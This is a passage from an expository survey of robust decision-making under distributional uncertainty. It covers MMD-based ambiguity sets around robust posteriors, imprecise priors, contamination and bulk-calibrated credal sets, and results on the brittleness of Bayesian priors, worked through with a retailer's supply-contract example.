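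Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, extend the method to several related data sources and add a version that filters out poorly fitting observations during training. Filtering helps if those observations are errors, but if one of them is the week the supplier failed, filtering removes the retailer's most valuable record.

Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, start from the difficulty of choosing a base measure at all. They replace the single guess with the worst distribution in a ball around it and minimise

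w × (worst expected cost over the ball) + (1 − w) × (average cost in the data),

where the weight w has to shrink to zero as data accumulate. Since a good guess is often unavailable, their main version centres the ball on the data as well. What is possible then depends on how far the ball reaches.

They prove that for every sample size, some weight w makes the estimate of the lowest achievable cost correct on average. The sample average underestimates that cost and the worst case over a large enough ball overestimates it, so some mixture of the two is right on average. The theorem doesn't give the value of w, and they suggest tuning it, for instance by resampling the data. Being correct on average is a weaker guarantee than either feasibility guarantee, because the estimate can be too low in about half of all samples.

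Their experiments trained a classifier to separate pairs of handwritten digits, such as 1 and 7, using about 14,000 to 15,000 images per pair and 100 random splits. Accuracy rose with the radius, peaked between 0.005 and 0.05, and then fell. The mixture did best overall, and the plain sample average had the lowest and most variable accuracy. Values of w from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar results, which supports the claim that the mixture makes the radius less critical. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiments do not show how well the method performs on images from a different source.

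### A kernel ball around a robust posterior

Dellaporta and colleagues keep a parametric model but stop assuming that it is right. Their robust sets use a Dirichlet process to express uncertainty about the true distribution, and fit the model to that:

1. Draw a distribution Q from the Dirichlet-process posterior. With α = 0 this amounts to giving the observations random weights.
2. Find the member of the model family closest to Q.
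3. Repeat, which gives a cloud of parameters that serves as the posterior.
4. Average the fitted models to get the centre of the ambiguity set.
5. Draw a ball around that centre.

Steps 2 and 5 measure distance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead of the KL divergence. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two outcomes are. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical outcomes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If ξ and ξ′ are independent draws from P, and ζ and ζ′ from Q, then

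MMD(P, Q)² = E k(ξ, ξ′) − 2 E k(ξ, ζ) + E k(ζ, ζ′).

With this kernel, the MMD between two distributions is never more than √2, or about 1.41, and moving a share s of the probability elsewhere changes the MMD by at most 1.41s. The retailer with a normal model loses about 1,000 in one week out of 200. Her KL divergence of the truth from the model was 200 times her radius, but those weeks add at most about 0.007 to the MMD. The MMD also stays finite when the truth includes outcomes that the model rules out.

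Bounded distances also protect the set's centre, since a distant outlier shifts the fitted model no more than a moderately distant one. In the example with one-fifth outliers, both KL-based sets ranked the deliberately bad alternative closer than the true distribution, while the robust set ranked the true distribution closer.

| Distance measured | To the true distribution | To the bad alternative |
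|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence from the posterior's models | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| KL divergence from the posterior predictive | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| MMD from the robust centre | 0.55 | 0.65 |

A ball with a radius between 0.55 and 0.65 contains the truth and excludes the bad alternative. This range is narrow, and the user would not know where it lies.

The paper's guarantee for the radius is frequentist. In at least a share 1 − δ of samples, the distance from the centre to the true distribution is at most

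(distance from the truth to the closest model) + C,

where C is a known constant that shrinks like 1/√N. A ball of that radius gives an upper bound on the true expected cost of every decision. The first term is unknown unless the user can estimate how wrong her family is, and Dellaporta and colleagues concede that the theoretical radius can be too cautious, so they recommend cross-validation. When a share η of the training data is contaminated, they bound the distance from the centre to the clean distribution by 4η + 2C. With 20 per cent contamination the first part alone is 0.8, on a scale that ends at 1.41.

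### Where the robust sets help

The inventory experiments again use costs of 3 and 8, with 20 observations and 100 repetitions. In one experiment, true demand has two peaks but the model is a normal distribution, which has only one. The standard posterior concentrates between the peaks, so the KL-based sets need a very large radius and lead to costly decisions. The robust posterior has two peaks, and its set performed clearly better.

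With one product, a plain MMD ball around the data, with no model, had a lower mean cost for most radii below 1, by no more than 1 unit, but a higher variance. With five products, both its mean cost and its variance were lower. Much of the gain over the KL-based sets therefore seems to come from the MMD distance rather than the posterior.

The robust posterior matters more when the training data contain errors. In the inventory problem, the robust set had the best combination of mean and variance at 10 or 20 per cent contamination, but both KL-based sets beat it when there was none. In a portfolio of five assets with 100 observations, contaminating three of the assets had practically no effect on the robust set. At 10 per cent contamination, the model-free ball did worse than the robust set for radii below 0.2 and about as well for radii above 0.2.

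In all the contaminated tests, the new data were clean, so it was right to ignore the outliers. A retailer has to judge for herself whether her own outliers are errors or signs of events that may recur, because the method cannot distinguish between the two.

It also needs more computing time, as Dellaporta and colleagues acknowledge, because the optimisation problem is more complex and sampling from the robust posterior takes longer.

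The small distance to extreme outcomes has a drawback. A ball with a radius of 0.1 lets an adversary move at least 7 per cent of the probability anywhere, so if losses have no upper limit, the worst-case mean loss is infinite. In practice, the method enforces its constraints only on a finite set of points that the user chooses. This keeps the answer finite, but it also puts a new limit on which outcomes count as possible. If the retailer's points run up to a loss of 1,000 and her estimated mean is 100, the worst case is at least about 164. If they stop at 150, it can be far lower.

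### Sets of priors

Instead of choosing one prior, the retailer can choose a set of them, update each, and plan for the worst of the resulting posteriors. Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from 1996, uses every Dirichlet prior with a given total weight s. If an event has occurred n_A times in N observations, its posterior mean probability lies between

n_A/(N + s) and (n_A + s)/(N + s).

With s = 2, the probability of supplier failure after 200 quiet weeks ranges from 0 to 1 per cent, whether she lists 20 other scenarios or 2,000. At the upper end, contract A has an expected gain of about −98.

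These priors give little protection against sampling error. If the worst scenario loses 120 and the average loss in her records is 100, the highest posterior mean is only 100.2. She would still need an ambiguity set to cover the rest of the sampling error. The priors also don't help with an outcome that they all exclude. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* separates ambiguity about the prior over a family of models from misspecification of the models' likelihoods, and a set of priors deals only with the ambiguity.

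### Contamination and bulk sets

The theory of imprecise probability calls a closed, convex set of distributions a credal set. The best-known example is Peter Huber's contamination model from 1964. It starts from a central distribution P and lets a share η of the probability come from any distribution at all. The adversary's best move is to put that share on the most expensive outcome, so the worst-case expected cost is

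(1 − η) × (expected cost under P) + η × (largest possible cost).

The rule of three suggests a value for η. If no unlisted outcome has occurred in 200 weeks, the total probability of such outcomes may still be 1.5 per cent. With this η, a mean loss of 100 and a largest conceivable loss of 1,000, the worst case is 113.5. The margin of 13.5 is far larger than the benchmark set's 0.86, but it covers outcomes that the benchmark leaves out. For contract A, the worst case is a weekly loss of about 149, so she chooses B.

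Without an upper limit on losses, the formula gives infinity for every decision and is useless for choosing between them. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, deal with this by learning a bounded region, the bulk, that holds nearly all of the probability:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to give every possible outcome a score, for instance its distance from the mean in standard deviations.
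3. Use the second part to pick a threshold, with a safety margin for sampling error.
4. Take as the bulk every outcome that scores below the threshold.
5. Apply the contamination formula inside the bulk only.

With confidence 1 − δ, the bulk then contains at least a fraction 1 − γ of the true distribution's probability. The safety margin in step 3 is √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of held-out observations. This margin is a lower limit on γ, and the second column of the table shows it at 95 per cent confidence.

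| Held-out observations | Smallest tail certified by the paper's method | Tail certified by using the largest held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 14% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 738 | 5% | 0.4% |

Chen, Berrett and colleagues say that needing roughly a thousand observations is a clear limitation. The last column shows an alternative that needs fewer and follows from the rule of three. If the threshold is the largest of the m held-out scores, a new observation exceeds it with probability at most about 3/m. A small retailer would do better with this rule, although one extreme week could make her bulk much larger and her decisions more cautious.

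In the paper's simulation with a Bayesian centre, five products have heavy-tailed demand, and 0, 10 or 20 per cent of the test weeks have surges that are absent from the training data. With surges, the bulk method had the lowest average of the cost's mean and standard deviation. Without surges, it was too cautious at large η, but came close to the best of the other methods when η was well chosen. It took 1.3 seconds in total, against 2.4 for Bayesian-DRO, 3.6 for the predictive KL ball and 23.5 for a Wasserstein method designed for outliers.

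Two tests on real data used other kinds of centre, so they support the contamination formula but give little evidence about posteriors. When models of house prices were trained on the eastern half of California and tested on the west, the contamination method had an average error of about 107,000 dollars, compared with 123,000 for a Wasserstein method. In classifying online comments, its accuracy for the worst-served group was 52 per cent, compared with 46 for the best competing method and 2 for ordinary training. Ordinary training had higher overall accuracy, at 89 per cent compared with 83.

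η can't be determined from the training data, because they don't show contamination that appears only later. The paper treats η as a budget to tune on validation data. The paper's upper bound on the true cost also includes a term for outcomes outside the bulk, which depends on how large the costs there can be. The optimisation drops this term because it can't be determined from the training data alone.

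This omission changes which of the two supply contracts the method picks. A bulk learned from 200 weeks without a supplier failure contains no failures. Within that bulk, contract A always gains slightly more than B, so the method picks A at every η. The original contamination model picks B if the retailer has specified what a failure would cost. The bulk method makes contamination practical for unbounded losses by leaving out the most extreme ones, so the retailer still has to add those by hand.

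### Can richer priors go wrong?

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that a prior over all distributions can fail even if it excludes none of them. They considered measurements that equal an unknown centre plus noise, with an ordinary prior on the centre and a prior based on a Dirichlet process for the noise. For some choices of base measure and some well-behaved true noise distributions, the posterior for the centre settles near a wrong value however much data arrives.

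The base measure causes the trouble. Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process are discrete, so the prior models observations that never repeat as independent draws from the base measure. The posterior over possible centres is therefore almost the same as under a parametric model with the base measure as its noise distribution, so misspecifying that distribution can still cause errors despite the flexible prior. If the base measure has heavy tails, then for some true noise distributions two wrong centres, one on each side of the truth, can fit better than the true one.

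The methods above avoid this problem. Bariletto and Ho put the Dirichlet process on the distribution of the data itself, with no separate centre to estimate. The observed frequencies have weight N/(α + N) in the posterior's centre, which approaches one as N grows. Dellaporta and colleagues estimate a parameter, but they compute it from each drawn distribution instead of giving it a likelihood. For other rich priors, a theorem that Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 gives a test. With independent data, the posterior converges to the true distribution if the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of it. Convergence here means that the expected value of every bounded, continuous cost approaches its true value. A prior can fail this test even if the truth is in its support in the ordinary sense.

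Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan raised a different objection in papers published in 2015. They proved that for continuous data, two people with almost identical models can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. They showed that any model and prior can yield almost any desired conclusion after a change that is tiny in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event.

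The argument works because precisely recorded data are improbable under every model. Suppose the retailer models a weekly loss as normal with a standard deviation of 10 and records it to the nearest 0.001. Even a loss at the centre of the distribution has a probability of only about 0.00004. Someone who wants a pessimistic conclusion can take every model with a low mean loss and move the probability of the recorded loss to other values. The altered models are almost identical to the originals, but they rule out the recorded loss, so they all get zero posterior probability.

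One reply is that nobody could make this change without knowing the data in advance. This is a good defence of a model fixed honestly beforehand, but it doesn't show that the model was right in such fine detail. Another reply is that whether the two models are close depends on the distance used. Removing an outcome that the original model allows makes the KL divergence from the original to the altered model infinite, so the two are not close under that stricter measure.

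The most practical reply is to record less detail. If every scenario on the retailer's list has a probability of at least 0.05, changing each probability by 0.0001 changes the likelihood of 200 weeks of records by a factor of at most about 1.5. Her coarse list therefore makes her posterior hard to overturn with small changes to the model, although it also leaves out supplier failure.
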